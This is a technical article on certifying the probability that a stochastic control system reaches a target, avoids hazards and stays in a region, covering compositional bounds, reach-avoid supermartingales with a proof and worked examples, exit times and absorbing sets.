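In the sequential case, guarantees of 0.9 for each part give a joint probability of at least 0.81, compared with 0.8 from the sum bound. In 1,000 runs, the sum bound allows for 100 failures to arrive safely and 100 separate failures to stay. The second proof limits failures after safe arrival to a tenth of the 900 runs that arrived, or 90. In general, the product ab exceeds the sum bound by (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the guaranteed probabilities for the two parts.

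The two readings of Neustroev and colleagues' specification give different guarantees. With ε = δ = 0.9, the guaranteed probability that a run arrives safely and then stays is 0.81 if δ is the probability of staying given safe arrival, and 0.8 if δ is the probability of staying among all runs.

The improvement is small here because both probabilities are high, but it grows quickly when they are lower or when there are more stages. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) apply the product rule to a navigation task. An agent must cross a square of nine rooms from one corner to the opposite one without touching a wall, while noise disturbs every step. They split the task into legs and train and certify a separate policy for each. Their best verified route has three legs, with certified probabilities of 72.3%,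 61.5% and 74.5%. The product rule gives a bound of about 33% for the whole route, while the sum bound gives 8.3%.

Each additional leg still lowers the result. In the same experiments, a direct policy between one pair of rooms is certified at 57.7%. A route through the room between them has two legs, certified at 75.1% and 71.4%. Their product is 53.6%, so the direct policy has the better guarantee, even though each leg is safer on its own.

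### The mismatch at the arrival set

The product rule requires the second proof to cover every state in which the first can end. The legs of the nine-room task meet this condition because each leg's initial set is the previous leg's whole target region.

For reaching and staying, an arrival set smaller than the target often gives a better joint guarantee than the target itself. Suppose a drone reaches the edge of its target with probability 0.9 and then stays in the target with probability 0.5. The joint guarantee is 0.45. If the drone instead reaches the core of the target with probability 0.88, and stays in the target from anywhere in the core with probability 0.95, the joint guarantee rises to 0.836.

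The system dX = aX dt + σX dW shows the same effect with exact numbers. Suppose a = 0.4 and σ = 2, the target runs from −1 to 1, the fixed hazard is at 10 and above, and the system starts at 1.5. The function xˢ with s = 0.8 then gives exact hitting probabilities. The arrival set is the interval from −c to c, for some c up to 1. Because the path is continuous, it enters this set at exactly c. The probability of arriving safely and then never leaving the target is therefore exactly the probability of arriving safely times the probability of never leaving the target from c.

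| c | Arrives safely | Stays from c | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

As c shrinks, the product approaches 0.78, the probability that the path eventually settles in the target without ever touching the hazard. For larger c, the product is lower because it leaves out more of the paths that make a safe excursion before they settle.

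The table also shows that combining proofs that do not fit together can overstate the probability of success. The system reaches the target safely with probability 0.93, and from 0.01 it stays with probability 0.97. Both figures are correct, and their product is about 0.90, but the true probability of avoiding the hazard and eventually staying is only 0.78. The difference comes from runs that enter the target, leave before they get down to 0.01, and then hit the hazard. Neither proof covers what happens between entering the target and getting down to 0.01.

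Meng and Liu deal with the mismatch through their definition of stability. For any distance r from the set A where the system should settle, and any ε > 0, there must be a smaller distance η such that a system within η of A stays within r of it with probability at least 1 − ε. To prove their result on convergence and staying, they multiply the probability of coming within η of A by the probability of then staying within r. The inner set in the certificate of Neustroev and colleagues serves the same purpose.

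The arrival set causes another difficulty if one policy brings the drone to the core and a different one holds it there. The proof of staying assumes that the holding policy stays active when the drone drifts from the core into the outer part of the target. If the controller chooses between the policies by position alone, it will switch back to the approach policy as soon as the drone leaves the core, and the proof will no longer apply. The controller therefore needs one bit of memory to store whether the drone has already reached the core.

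### When the best policy needs memory

Memory can also matter when there is only one stage. Omidi and colleagues maximise the probability of reaching a goal before a hazard, subject to a limit on the probability of ever hitting the hazard. They prove that the best stationary policy, which chooses actions (possibly at random) based only on the current state, can fall short of the best policy that may also use the past by a margin arbitrarily close to 1.

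One example has three states: a start, a goal and a hazard. Once the system reaches the goal or the hazard, it stays there. In the start state, the controller can either wait, which changes nothing, or try. Trying leaves the system in the start state with probability 0.9, moves it to the goal with probability 0.1(1 − β), and moves it to the hazard with probability 0.1β, where β is between 0 and 1. The probability of reaching the hazard must not exceed β(1 − β).

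Let β = 0.01, so that the limit is 0.0099. A stationary policy that tries with any positive probability at each step will keep trying until the system leaves the start state. Such a policy hits the hazard with probability 0.01, which exceeds the limit. Trying less often delays the outcome but doesn't change this probability. The only stationary policy within the limit never tries, so it reaches the goal with probability 0.

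A policy with memory can randomly choose a plan before the first step and commit to it. With probability 0.99 it keeps trying until the system leaves the start state, and otherwise it waits forever. It hits the hazard with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, exactly the limit, and reaches the goal with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. For general β, this policy reaches the goal with probability (1 − β)², which tends to 1 as β tends to 0, while the stationary policy's probability of reaching the goal remains 0.

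A clock can replace the memory of the lottery. Omidi and colleagues note that some policy based only on the current state and the time gives the same probabilities. At step t, it tries with the probability that a lottery run still in the start state is one of those committed to trying:

0.99 · 0.9ᵗ / (0.99 · 0.9ᵗ + 0.01)

This is 0.99 at the first step, about 0.34 after 50 steps and about 0.003 after 100. The longer the system has stayed in the start state, the more likely it is that the lottery would have selected waiting.

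The example depends on a finely chosen limit. If we raise the limit from 0.0099 to 0.01, the stationary policy that always tries is allowed, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.99. The theorem proves that the gap can be very large, but it does not show that large gaps are common. In the ship experiment, Omidi and colleagues compare their optimal policy with a stationary one built from the same solution. The optimal policy is at most 16% more likely to reach the port (0.160 versus 0.138), and at several safety levels there is no difference. Some other stationary policy might do better than the one they tested, which would make the gap smaller.

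The theorem is compatible with a result of Etessami and colleagues. They prove that randomised policies without memory are sufficient when the goal is to reach several sets with given probabilities and the system never leaves any of these sets once it enters. Their result doesn't cover Omidi and colleagues' example, because waiting forever in the start state counts as safe there but doesn't reach any set. If we add a parking state that the system can enter from the start state and never leave, a stationary policy can match the lottery exactly. It tries with probability about 0.999 at each step and parks otherwise, so it parks in 1% of runs overall.

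Outside this special case, Etessami and colleagues find that a policy may need both memory and randomness. In one of their examples, a controller must give each of two states a positive probability of being visited infinitely often. It can achieve either objective alone with probability 1. But if a memoryless policy gives the second objective any positive probability, the first has probability 0, because the policy has the same chance of leaving the first state at every visit and so eventually leaves for good. A policy with memory can give both objectives positive probability by tossing a coin on the first visit and sticking to the result. Staying in a region also depends on the infinite future, so the same problem can arise there.

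A controller can also need memory when the system can pass through the hazard and continue. After the first contact, further caution cannot save the run, so a controller that is also meant to save fuel should behave differently from then on, even in states where it would otherwise have been careful. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) treats this problem over a finite horizon, where the system must stay safe at all times with a required probability. The optimal policy is a random mixture of two deterministic policies, and it needs one extra bit to record whether the run has been safe so far. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) also adds binary variables to the state, and finds that over an infinite horizon, policies satisfying such a requirement depend in general on the history.

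Once the extra bit is part of the state, the certificates described earlier apply again. But the usual neural policy computes a fixed action from the physical state alone, so it has no memory and cannot randomise. Even if no such network meets a joint specification, a controller with the extra bit may still do so.

### The case for separate proofs

Despite these losses, separate proofs may be the only ones an engineer can find. Žikelić and colleagues first tried to learn and certify a single policy for the whole nine-room task, using the method from their earlier reach-avoid work. The policy occasionally hit a wall, and the procedure timed out without proving any positive probability of success. They then split the task into legs, with up to four hours of computation for each, and obtained the 33% guarantee, which is still low for a robot that should not hit walls.

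The simplest route, through the bottom right room, could not be certified, but the results showed which legs had failed, so the algorithm could use another route. A single failed proof for the whole task would not have shown which part was difficult. Even a failed leg does not prove that the policy is unsafe, because the method may just have been unable to find a certificate.

Neustroev and colleagues show that omitting some of their conditions for reaching, avoiding and staying leaves a certificate for reach-avoid alone or for staying alone. An engineer can therefore choose which part to prove first, for example by proving the stay guarantee for an existing holding controller before anyone has trained a policy to bring the system to the region where that controller takes over.

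Separate proofs are easier to reuse when part of a system changes. Etessami and colleagues give a rule for two components in which the output of the first controls the second. One proof shows that the first component's output has a certain property with probability at least r₂. The other shows that whenever its input has that property with at least this probability, the second component meets its own requirement with probability at least r₃. Together they prove that the combined system meets the requirement with probability at least r₃. An engineer who replaces the first component has to redo only the first proof.

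*VeRecycle* (2025) supports reuse within a single reach-avoid proof by recovering guarantees from an existing certificate after the system changes. This can save a lot of work, since finding a certificate for a neural policy usually means training a second network and checking it repeatedly. If a drone has separate approach and holding policies, retraining the holding policy does not invalidate the proof of safe arrival. The new stay proof must cover the same core, or at least every state where the approach can end.

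## Certifying reaching and avoiding with one function

The reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM), whose single failure probability covers both properties, combines two older certificates, one for reaching and one for avoiding.

### One certificate for each property

A ranking supermartingale proves that a system reaches its target. It is a continuous function V that is nonnegative everywhere and, for some fixed ε > 0, satisfies

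E[V(x')] ≤ V(x) − ε

at every state x outside the target. As Chatterjee and colleagues recount, computer scientists first used such functions to prove that programs with random choices terminate. For a controlled system, the function bounds the mean arrival time by V(x)/ε, as before, so the system reaches the target with probability 1. It gives no information about hazards, so a drone that grazes a building on every flight can still have a ranking supermartingale. Nor can it prove a probability below 1. If some state outside the target leaves the system any chance of never arriving, no ranking supermartingale exists.

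Prajna used supermartingale certificates called stochastic barrier functions to show that a system avoids hazards with a required probability p. Such a function V is nonnegative, at most 1 on the initial set and at least λ = 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set. It also satisfies E[V(x')] ≤ V(x) wherever V(x) ≤ λ. These conditions ensure that the system enters the unsafe set with probability at most 1 − p, but they don't require it to make any progress. A drone that never takes off satisfies the condition on E[V(x')] trivially, because V never changes.

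### The reach-avoid supermartingale

Žikelić and colleagues combine the two definitions. A RASM is a continuous function V with four properties:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 on the initial set.
3. V(x) ≥ λ on the unsafe set.
4. For some ε > 0, E[V(x')] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ λ.

If such a function exists, then from every initial state the system has a probability of at least p of reaching the target without first touching the hazard.

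Condition 4 is stricter than the barrier condition because V must fall by at least ε on average, but more lenient because it exempts the target. The exemption matters for systems that cannot stay safe forever. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with Gaussian noise and a bounded safe region. Such a system eventually leaves the region with probability 1, so no barrier function can prove a positive probability of permanent safety. The system may still be very likely to reach its target first, and a RASM can prove this. Because of the exemption, the theorem covers the run only until the system reaches the target.

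The theorem also assumes that the system never leaves the region on which V is defined. Cao and colleagues point out that otherwise the expectation in condition 4 is undefined, because V has no value at some possible next states. They extend V with values of at least λ outside the region, so leaving it counts as a failure.

### The proof

Assume the initial state x₀ is outside the target, since otherwise there is nothing to prove. Let T be the first time the system is in the target or V is at least λ. Define a process M that equals V before T. If V is at least λ at time T, M equals λ from then on. Otherwise the system has entered the target, and M equals 0 from then on.

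M is a nonnegative supermartingale. Before T, the system is outside the target and V is below λ, so condition 4 applies and V falls by at least ε on average in the next step. M falls by at least as much on average, because stopping never replaces V with a larger value. After T, M is constant.

M starts at V(x₀) ≤ 1. By the maximal inequality, it reaches λ with probability at most 1/λ = 1 − p.

It remains to show that every run stops, apart from a set of runs with probability zero. M loses at least ε on average in each step before T, so after n steps

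0 ≤ E[Mₙ] ≤ V(x₀) − ε · E[min(T, n)]

Hence E[min(T, n)] is at most V(x₀)/ε for every n, and so is the mean of T. A random time with a finite mean is finite with probability 1. (The appendix of Žikelić and colleagues omits the division by ε, but the argument needs only a finite mean.)

With probability 1, then, M ends at either 0 or λ. It ends at λ with probability at most 1 − p, so it ends at 0 with probability at least p. When M ends at 0, the system has entered the target and V has stayed below λ the whole time. Since V is at least λ on the unsafe set, the system has not entered that set.

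### Why reaching costs no extra failure probability

A run can fail by hitting the hazard or by never reaching either the hazard or the target. The strict decrease ensures that the second kind of failure has probability zero, so the probability of hitting the hazard can be as high as 1 − p. Chatterjee and colleagues note that the bound on this probability would hold even with ε = 0. The proof uses a positive ε only to show that the run stops.

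Suppose a drone crashes on 10% of its flights and lands on its pad on the other 90%. Separate proofs that it avoids crashing and that it reaches the pad, each with probability at least 0.9, guarantee only a 0.8 probability of doing both, because the sum bound allows for flights that miss the pad without crashing. A RASM rules out such flights, so it can prove a bound equal to, or arbitrarily close to, the true probability of 0.9.

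A ranking supermartingale would also prevent the loss from adding failure probabilities, because it proves that the system reaches the target with probability 1, so that part of the sum is zero. But no ranking supermartingale exists for this drone, because it might crash, and a wrecked drone never reaches the pad. A RASM can assign the wrecked state a value above λ, where condition 4 does not apply.

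Even when a ranking supermartingale exists, it may give a poor bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set. On the balancing pendulum, Žikelić and colleagues certified a reach-avoid probability of 47.9% by training a ranking supermartingale and then comparing its values on the initial and unsafe sets. With a RASM, they certified 92.1%.

### A random walk with a known answer

Suppose a robot moves along a line of whole-numbered positions. At each step it moves one place towards 0 with probability 0.6 and one place away with probability 0.4. It starts at 2, the target is 0, and positions of 10 and above are unsafe. The standard formula for such walks gives the probability that it reaches 10 before 0:

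(1.5² − 1) / (1.5¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 0.022

The exact reach-avoid probability is therefore 97.8%. The simplest RASM is V(x) = x/2, which equals 1 at the start and 5 at the edge of the hazard, and falls by 0.1 per step on average. It proves a probability of 1 − 1/5, or 80%. Steeper functions again do better:

| V(x) | V at 10 | Certified probability | Bound on mean time until the run stops |
|---|---|---|---|
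| x/2 | 5 | 80% | 10 steps |
| 1.4^(x − 2) | 14.8 | 93.2% | 120 steps |
| (1.49^x − 1)/1.22 | 43.4 | 97.7% | 620 steps |
| Exact value | – | 97.8% | 8.9 steps |

The third function improves on the second partly because it is 0 in the target. The second is still about 0.51 there, which the proof doesn't need because M drops to 0 when the system reaches the target.

With 1.5 in place of 1.49, the third function would give the exact hazard probability, but it would then stay constant on average and violate condition 4. In this example, RASMs can therefore prove every probability below the exact one, but not the exact one. As the base approaches 1.5, ε shrinks towards zero and the bound on the mean time becomes useless. An engineer who also needs a good estimate of the arrival time can use x/2 for the time and the steeper function for the probability.

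### Why the method excludes probability 1

If p = 1, then λ = 1/(1 − p) is infinite, so a RASM would have to be infinite on the unsafe set. A continuous function on a closed and bounded region has a finite maximum, so no RASM exists unless the unsafe set is empty. The maximal inequality could not give probability 1 either, because its bound a/b is positive whenever a is positive. If the unsafe set is empty, condition 3 has no effect, condition 4 applies everywhere outside the target, and the RASM becomes a ranking supermartingale.

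Some systems are certain to avoid a hazard, for example because their disturbances are too weak to push them into it. An engineer can then look for a region that contains the initial states but no hazards, and that the system cannot leave under any possible disturbance. Because the system stays in this region, a ranking supermartingale on it proves reach-avoid with probability 1.

A family of RASMs, one for each p below 1, also proves that the specification holds with probability 1, even in some cases where no ranking supermartingale exists. Suppose the robot on the line moves left or right with probability one half each, starts at 1 and faces no hazard. It reaches 0 with probability 1, but its mean arrival time is infinite, so no ranking supermartingale exists. The function that equals x(40 − x)/39 up to x = 20 and stays constant from there is a RASM for p = 0.9. Similar functions that level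 off further out are RASMs for every p below 1.

### A better bound from the same function

In their later work on compositional policies, Žikelić and colleagues show that every RASM proves slightly more than p. Where V is at most λ, a fall of ε is a fall of at least the fraction ε/λ, so

E[V(x')] ≤ γ · V(x), with γ = 1 − ε/λ

This means that V(xₜ)/γᵗ is a supermartingale until the run stops. If V takes at least N steps to climb from 1 to λ, this process is at least λ/γᴺ when V reaches λ. The maximal inequality then bounds the failure probability by γᴺ/λ instead of 1/λ.

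The paper finds a suitable N by assuming that the system moves at most a distance Δ per step and that V has Lipschitz constant L. V then rises by at most L·Δ per step, and N is (λ − 1)/(L·Δ), rounded down. For the robot with V(x) = x/2, γ is 0.98 and N is 8, which raises the certified probability from 80% to 83%. The theorem does not apply to Gaussian noise, which is unbounded and so allows no such Δ.

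Žikelić and colleagues describe the new bound as exponentially tighter in λ. In their example, with γ = 0.99, L = 5 and Δ = 0.1, the certified probability for λ = 100 rises from 99% to 99.87%. But this case cannot occur in their environment, a square with sides of length 3. Two points in the square are at most 6 apart in the distance the paper uses (horizontal plus vertical), so a function with L = 5 varies by at most 30, and λ cannot exceed 31. A larger λ requires a steeper function, which cancels the gain in N. However large λ is, N cannot exceed the number of steps from the initial set to the hazard. In this square that is at most 60, so with γ = 0.99 the failure bound shrinks by at most 45%. For λ = 10, the theorem raises the certified probability from 90% to 91.7%, which is still useful because it requires no new certificate.

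### Chaining legs in the nine-room task

Small improvements in certified probability matter more when a task has many legs, because the legs' probabilities multiply. For all ten legs of a task to succeed with probability 0.9, each needs a probability of about 0.9895, so each RASM must rise by a factor of about 95.

Žikelić and colleagues test CLAPS, their algorithm for choosing and certifying the legs, on the nine-room task. The algorithm represents the task as a graph whose nodes are small squares at the centres of the rooms and whose edges are possible legs. The graph has no cycles, so the algorithm can process each room after all the rooms that lead into it. For each leg into a room, it trains a policy and a RASM, using binary search to find the highest probability it can certify. It multiplies this probability by the best bound found for the room where the leg starts, and keeps the largest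 product as the new room's bound. If a room's bound is below the probability required for the whole task, the algorithm doesn't train any legs from that room, since they can't raise the bound.

The published results include an example of this rule's effect. Each room's label gives its column and row, with the start at (0,0) and the goal at (2,2). From (0,1), the agent can go to (2,1) in one leg with a certified probability of 61.5%. It can also go through (1,1) and (1,2) in three legs, with probabilities of 72.2%, 73.3% and 68.5%, which multiply to 36%. The algorithm keeps the single leg, which is part of the route with the 33% guarantee.

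That figure probably understates how well the policies work. In the sample runs that Žikelić and colleagues plot for this route, the agent never touches a wall. If failure rates were close to the certified limits, about two runs in three would fail. A few runs can't rule out rare collisions, but they suggest that much of the gap comes from the certificates rather than the policies.

### Certifying the logarithm

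High probabilities require steep certificates. For p = 0.9999, V must rise from 1 to 10,000 between the initial and unsafe sets. A computer usually checks condition 4 at grid points, with a safety margin for the states in between. A steeper certificate needs a larger margin or a finer grid.

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having the network represent W = ln V instead of V. For the same guaranteed probability p, W has to rise only from 0 to about 9.2, so the network can be much less steep.

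The decrease condition must still apply to V = e^W, so the average of e^W has to fall, not just the average of W. For the robot with a 60% chance of moving towards 0, W(x) = (x − 2)·ln 3 falls on average at every step and equals 8·ln 3 at the edge of the hazard. If that were enough, the robot would reach the hazard with probability at most 1/3⁸, about 0.015%, but the true probability is 2.2%.

### A separate certificate for each number of remaining steps

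A RASM uses the same function at all times. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) instead uses a function R(x, i) that depends on the number i of steps left before a deadline. R bounds the probability of success from below, whereas V bounds the probability of failure from above.

The exact probability of success with i steps left follows a simple recursion. It is 1 in the target and 0 in the hazard. Elsewhere, it is 0 if no steps are left, and otherwise it equals the expected probability of success from the next state with i − 1 steps left. R must satisfy the same rules as inequalities:

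- R(x, i) ≤ 1 in the target and R(x, i) ≤ 0 in the hazard.
- R(x, 0) ≤ 0 everywhere else.
- R(x, i) ≤ E[R(x', i − 1)] everywhere else, for i ≥ 1.

By induction on i, R never exceeds the true probability of success. The probability of success within H steps from any initial state is therefore at least the lowest value of R on the initial set with H steps left. This bound also holds without a deadline, because removing the deadline cannot make a successful run fail.

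Mazouz and colleagues use polynomials for R, which lets them search for a certificate by convex optimisation. They require R to be nonnegative, so R would have to be exactly 0 throughout the hazard. But a polynomial that is 0 throughout a region is 0 everywhere, so they allow small violations of the inequalities and subtract them from the final bound.

On a linear model of an aircraft with three state variables, polynomials of degree 6 gave these results:

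| Steps allowed | Certified probability | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 1 minute |
| 20 | 0.82 | 4 minutes |
| 30 | 0.99 | 19 minutes |

In simulation, the aircraft succeeded in 99% of runs. With a single polynomial for all 30 steps, the method needed degree 24 to prove a success probability of at least 0.70. In a two-dimensional example with a simulated success rate of 96%, the method proved a lower bound of 0.95 for 20 steps using time-varying polynomials of degree 10, compared with 0.89 using a single polynomial of degree 24. Time-varying polynomials take more computing time, which in the worst case grows with the cube of the number of steps.

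As stated, the single-polynomial version wrongly omits the condition that R is at most 0 outside the target when no steps are left. Without this condition, the theorem implies that a system that never moves reaches the target with probability 1, because a function that is 1 on the initial set and 0 in the hazard meets all the other conditions. The ε in the RASM rules out this case. In the two-dimensional example, Gaussian noise eventually pushes the system out of the bounded region between target and hazard, so a bound on success without a deadline is still justified, but a bound on success within a fixed number of steps does not follow.

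This problem also affects the same paper's comparison with RASMs. For one initial set of the two-dimensional example, Mazouz and colleagues prove a probability bound of 0.97 with a single polynomial and 0.54 with a polynomial RASM, both of degree 24. The RASM had to satisfy a stricter condition, with no allowance for small violations. The time-varying results do not have this problem, because their conditions include the condition for zero remaining steps.

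### When a certificate must exist

A search for a certificate can fail because none of the chosen type exists, even if the system meets its specification. Necessary and sufficient conditions rule out this failure. Cao and colleagues compare several, mostly from earlier work by co-author Bai Xue.

Suppose first that the system cannot stay outside both the target and the hazard forever. Then the reach-avoid probability is at least p on the initial set if and only if there is a function v that is at least p on that set, at most 1 in the target, at most 0 in the hazard, and satisfies v(x) ≤ E[v(x')] elsewhere. In this case, v does not need to strictly increase in expectation. When the reach-avoid probability is at least p on the initial set, it meets these conditions itself, so such a function exists.

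For systems that might wander forever, the last condition needs a discount factor d between 0 and 1:

h(x) ≤ d · E[h(x')]

If the system stands still, the condition becomes h ≤ d·h, which forces h to be at most 0, so h cannot prove a positive probability. For a single initial state, a bounded function of this kind exists for every p strictly below the true reach-avoid probability. This is because, if the system broke down with probability 1 − d at each step, its probability of success, as a function of the starting state, would satisfy the condition exactly and approach the true probability as d tends to 1. The robot's run lasts 8.9 steps on average, so d = 0.999 lowers its 97.8% probability of success by at most 0.9 percentage points. Cao and colleagues say it is an open question whether one function and one d always suffice for a whole set of initial states.

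Every RASM can be converted into a discounted certificate by taking h = 1 − (1 − p)·V and d = 1/(1 + (1 − p)·ε). As with the RASM, the decrease condition then applies only on part of the state space, where h is nonnegative. A discounted certificate of this form therefore exists whenever a RASM does, and searching for one may succeed more often than searching for a RASM.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional linear system adapted from the first RASM paper, with at most ten rounds of training. For p = 0.8, networks with two hidden layers of four units were enough for the discounted certificates but not for RASMs. With eight units per layer, both succeeded. The combination of a separate barrier function and ranking supermartingale failed with both network sizes, even for p = 0.6. Polynomials of degree 4 satisfied its conditions for p = 0.8, so these failures came from the training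 procedure.

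## When a noisy system can stay in a region at all

The guarantee of a RASM ends when the system enters the target. Whether the system can then stay there forever depends largely on whether the noise fades somewhere inside the target. Two systems on the interval from −1 to 1 illustrate the difference. They have the same drift, which pulls the state towards 0, but different noise:

- Constant noise: dX = −X dt + σ dW, with σ² = 0.1
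- Fading noise: dX = −X dt + X dW

### Constant noise

In the constant-noise system, an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the noise pushes the state out of the interval within one time unit with probability at least p, where p > 0 is the same for every starting state in the interval. The probability of staying for n time units is therefore at most (1 − p)ⁿ. This tends to zero as n grows, so the system eventually leaves with probability 1.

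This may take a long time, though. Let u(x) be the mean time until the system leaves, starting from x. While the system is inside the interval, the expected remaining time falls by one unit per unit of time, so the generator gives Gu = −1:

−x·u'(x) + 0.05·u''(x) = −1, with u(−1) = u(1) = 0

Multiplying both sides by 20·e^(−10x²) turns the left side into the derivative of e^(−10x²)·u'(x). By symmetry, u'(0) = 0. Integrating twice gives

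u(0) = 20 · ∫₀¹ e^(10z²) · (∫₀ᶻ e^(−10t²) dt) dz ≈ 6,546

Starting from 0, the system therefore stays for about 6,500 time units on average. *Mean first exit times of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes in high-dimensional spaces* (Kersting, Orvieto and colleagues, 2022) proves this formula for any number of dimensions.

The mean exit time is very sensitive to the noise. Large deviation theory, which *The stochastic Airy operator at large temperature* (2019) applies to the same process, predicts that it grows exponentially with the height of the energy barrier at the edge relative to the noise. Here the exponent is 1/σ². Doubling σ² to 0.2 cuts the mean exit time to 66 time units, while halving it to 0.05 raises it to about 99 million.

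The number of state variables matters too. Suppose that 100 coordinates each follow the constant-noise equation independently, and that the region is the ball of radius 1. The formula gives a mean exit time from the centre of only 0.11, compared with 0.10 for noise without drift. Each coordinate has a long-run variance of 0.05, so the typical distance from the centre is √5, or about 2.2, well outside the ball. Kersting and colleagues prove that the drift's effect on the mean exit time disappears as the dimension grows.

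### Fading noise

In the fading-noise system, the noise weakens as the state approaches 0, and a system that starts at 0 stays there. To find the probability of staying from another state x, apply the generator to a power of |x|:

G|x|ˢ = ½·s·(s − 3)·|x|ˢ

This is zero for s = 3. The expected value of |X|³ is therefore constant if we freeze the process when |X| first reaches either 1 or some small level c. Let q be the probability that it reaches 1 first. Then

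|x|³ = q · 1 + (1 − q) · c³

As c tends to zero, q tends to |x|³, the probability that the system ever reaches the edge. The noise is still active at the edge, so a path that reaches it immediately crosses it. The probability of staying forever is therefore exactly 1 − |x|³.

An engineer would probably try V = x² first. Its generator is −x², which is never positive, so the maximal inequality gives a stay probability of at least 1 − x².

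| Starting state | Exact stay probability | Bound from x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.271 | 0.19 |

The bound is correct, but at 0.1 it overstates the risk of leaving tenfold.

### Absorbing sets

Tkachev and Abate (2012) give a general result for discrete time in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*. They call a set absorbing if a system in any of its states stays in the set at the next step with probability 1. If we observe the two systems once per time unit, the point 0 is an absorbing set for the fading-noise system, while the constant-noise system has no non-empty absorbing set inside the interval.

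Their theorem requires the region to be compact (closed and bounded, for states that are lists of numbers) and the transitions to be weakly continuous. Weak continuity means, roughly, that a small change in the present state changes the distribution of the next state only slightly. Under these conditions, the probability of staying in the region forever is zero from every state if and only if the region contains no non-empty absorbing set.

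A system that starts in an absorbing set inside the region stays in the region with probability 1, which proves one direction. For the other direction, let A₀ be the region, and let Aₙ be the set of states from which the system is certain to stay for n steps. A state belongs to Aₙ₊₁ if it is in the region and its next state is in Aₙ with probability 1. The sets can only shrink as n grows.

In the system x' = 0.5x + w on the interval from −1 to 1, with w uniformly distributed between −0.51 and 0.51, the next state can be as far from 0 as 0.5|x| + 0.51. This is at most 1 if |x| ≤ 0.98, so A₁, the set of states certain to stay in the interval for one step, runs from −0.98 to 0.98. Repeating the calculation gives half-widths of 0.94, 0.86, 0.70 and 0.38 for A₂ to A₅. A₆ is empty, so no starting state is certain to stay for six steps.

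The states that belong to every Aₙ form an absorbing set, since the next state from any of them is also in every Aₙ with probability 1. If the region contains no non-empty absorbing set, no state belongs to every Aₙ. Weak continuity makes each Aₙ compact, and a shrinking sequence of non-empty compact sets always has a point in common, so some Aₘ must be empty. The probability of staying for m steps is then below 1 from every state. By continuity and compactness, this probability attains a maximum ρ, which is therefore also below 1. The probability of staying for k·m steps is at most ρᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

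The largest stay probability in such a region is therefore either 0 or 1. Values in between, such as the 0.875 in the table, occur only if the region also contains states from which staying is certain.

The region has to be bounded. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026), in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, describe a casino that lends to its customers. A gambler wins or loses one dollar on each coin toss. The coin is fair while the gambler is solvent but favours the casino while the gambler is in debt. Suppose the chance of winning while in debt is 0.45. From a debt of k dollars, the gambler returns to solvency with probability (0.45/0.55)ᵏ, so a gambler who owes one dollar stays in debt forever with probability about 18%. Yet the set of debts contains no non-empty absorbing set, because enough wins in a row can clear any debt. Abate and Ichtchenko use the term "absorbing region"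 more loosely, for sets from which the probability of returning to some other set is at most some constant less than 1.

An absorbing set also does not guarantee that a system starting near it can stay in the region. For the system dX = 0.4X dt + 0.84X dW discussed earlier, 0 is absorbing, but a path starting from any other state eventually leaves any bounded region with probability 1.

The theorem also implies that a system with unbounded disturbances can stay in a bounded set. For example, if Gaussian noise is multiplied by the state, its effect can vanish as the state approaches 0. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) makes the common claim that systems with unbounded disturbances leave any bounded set with probability 1. This is true when Gaussian noise of fixed strength is added to the state at each step, but not in general.

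Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, distinguish the same two cases. If the region has a part that the system never leaves, the stay probability equals the probability of reaching that part safely. Otherwise, the stay probability is zero. Their continuity assumption is stronger than Tkachev and Abate's and excludes noise that fades to nothing at a single point. In the fading-noise system, a path that stays forever approaches 0 without reaching it.

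### How a tiny modelling error changes the answer

Tkachev and Abate show that the stay probability can depend on arbitrarily small details of the model. Take any system whose largest stay probability is 1, and choose a small δ > 0. At each step, the modified system follows its usual rule with probability 1 − δ, and otherwise jumps to a random state drawn from a fixed distribution that gives some probability r > 0 to states outside the region. This changes the expected next value of any function bounded by 1 by at most 2δ. But from every state, the system now stays for one step with probability at most 1 − δr, so the largest probability of staying forever falls from 1 to 0, however small δ is.

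Over a limited time, the change matters much less. If δ is one in a million, the jumps lower the probability of staying for 1,000 steps by at most 0.001.

Physical systems behave similarly. Suppose the fading-noise system also has weak background noise of strength η = 0.01, so its total variance per unit of time is X² + η². It then leaves the interval with probability 1, but starting from 0 this takes about π/(6η³) ≈ 520,000 time units on average. A model that omits the background noise gives a stay probability of 1 from 0.

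Data alone can never support the claim that a system has a positive probability of staying in a region forever, because any finite set of measurements is almost equally compatible with a model that includes rare jumps out of the region. Tkachev and Abate note that approximate transition probabilities can sometimes rule out a non-empty absorbing set in a region, but can never show that one exists. A claim that the system stays forever has to rest on other knowledge, such as a physical reason why the disturbance has a strict limit or vanishes at a certain state.

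An engineer can still test a certificate on the real system and detect larger errors in the model. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, propose a monitor that tracks the wealth from a simulated bet against the expected-decrease condition. The wealth starts at 1 and grows whenever the certificate's value rises more than the condition allows on average. The monitor raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 100. If the condition holds, the wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale, so by the maximal inequality the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

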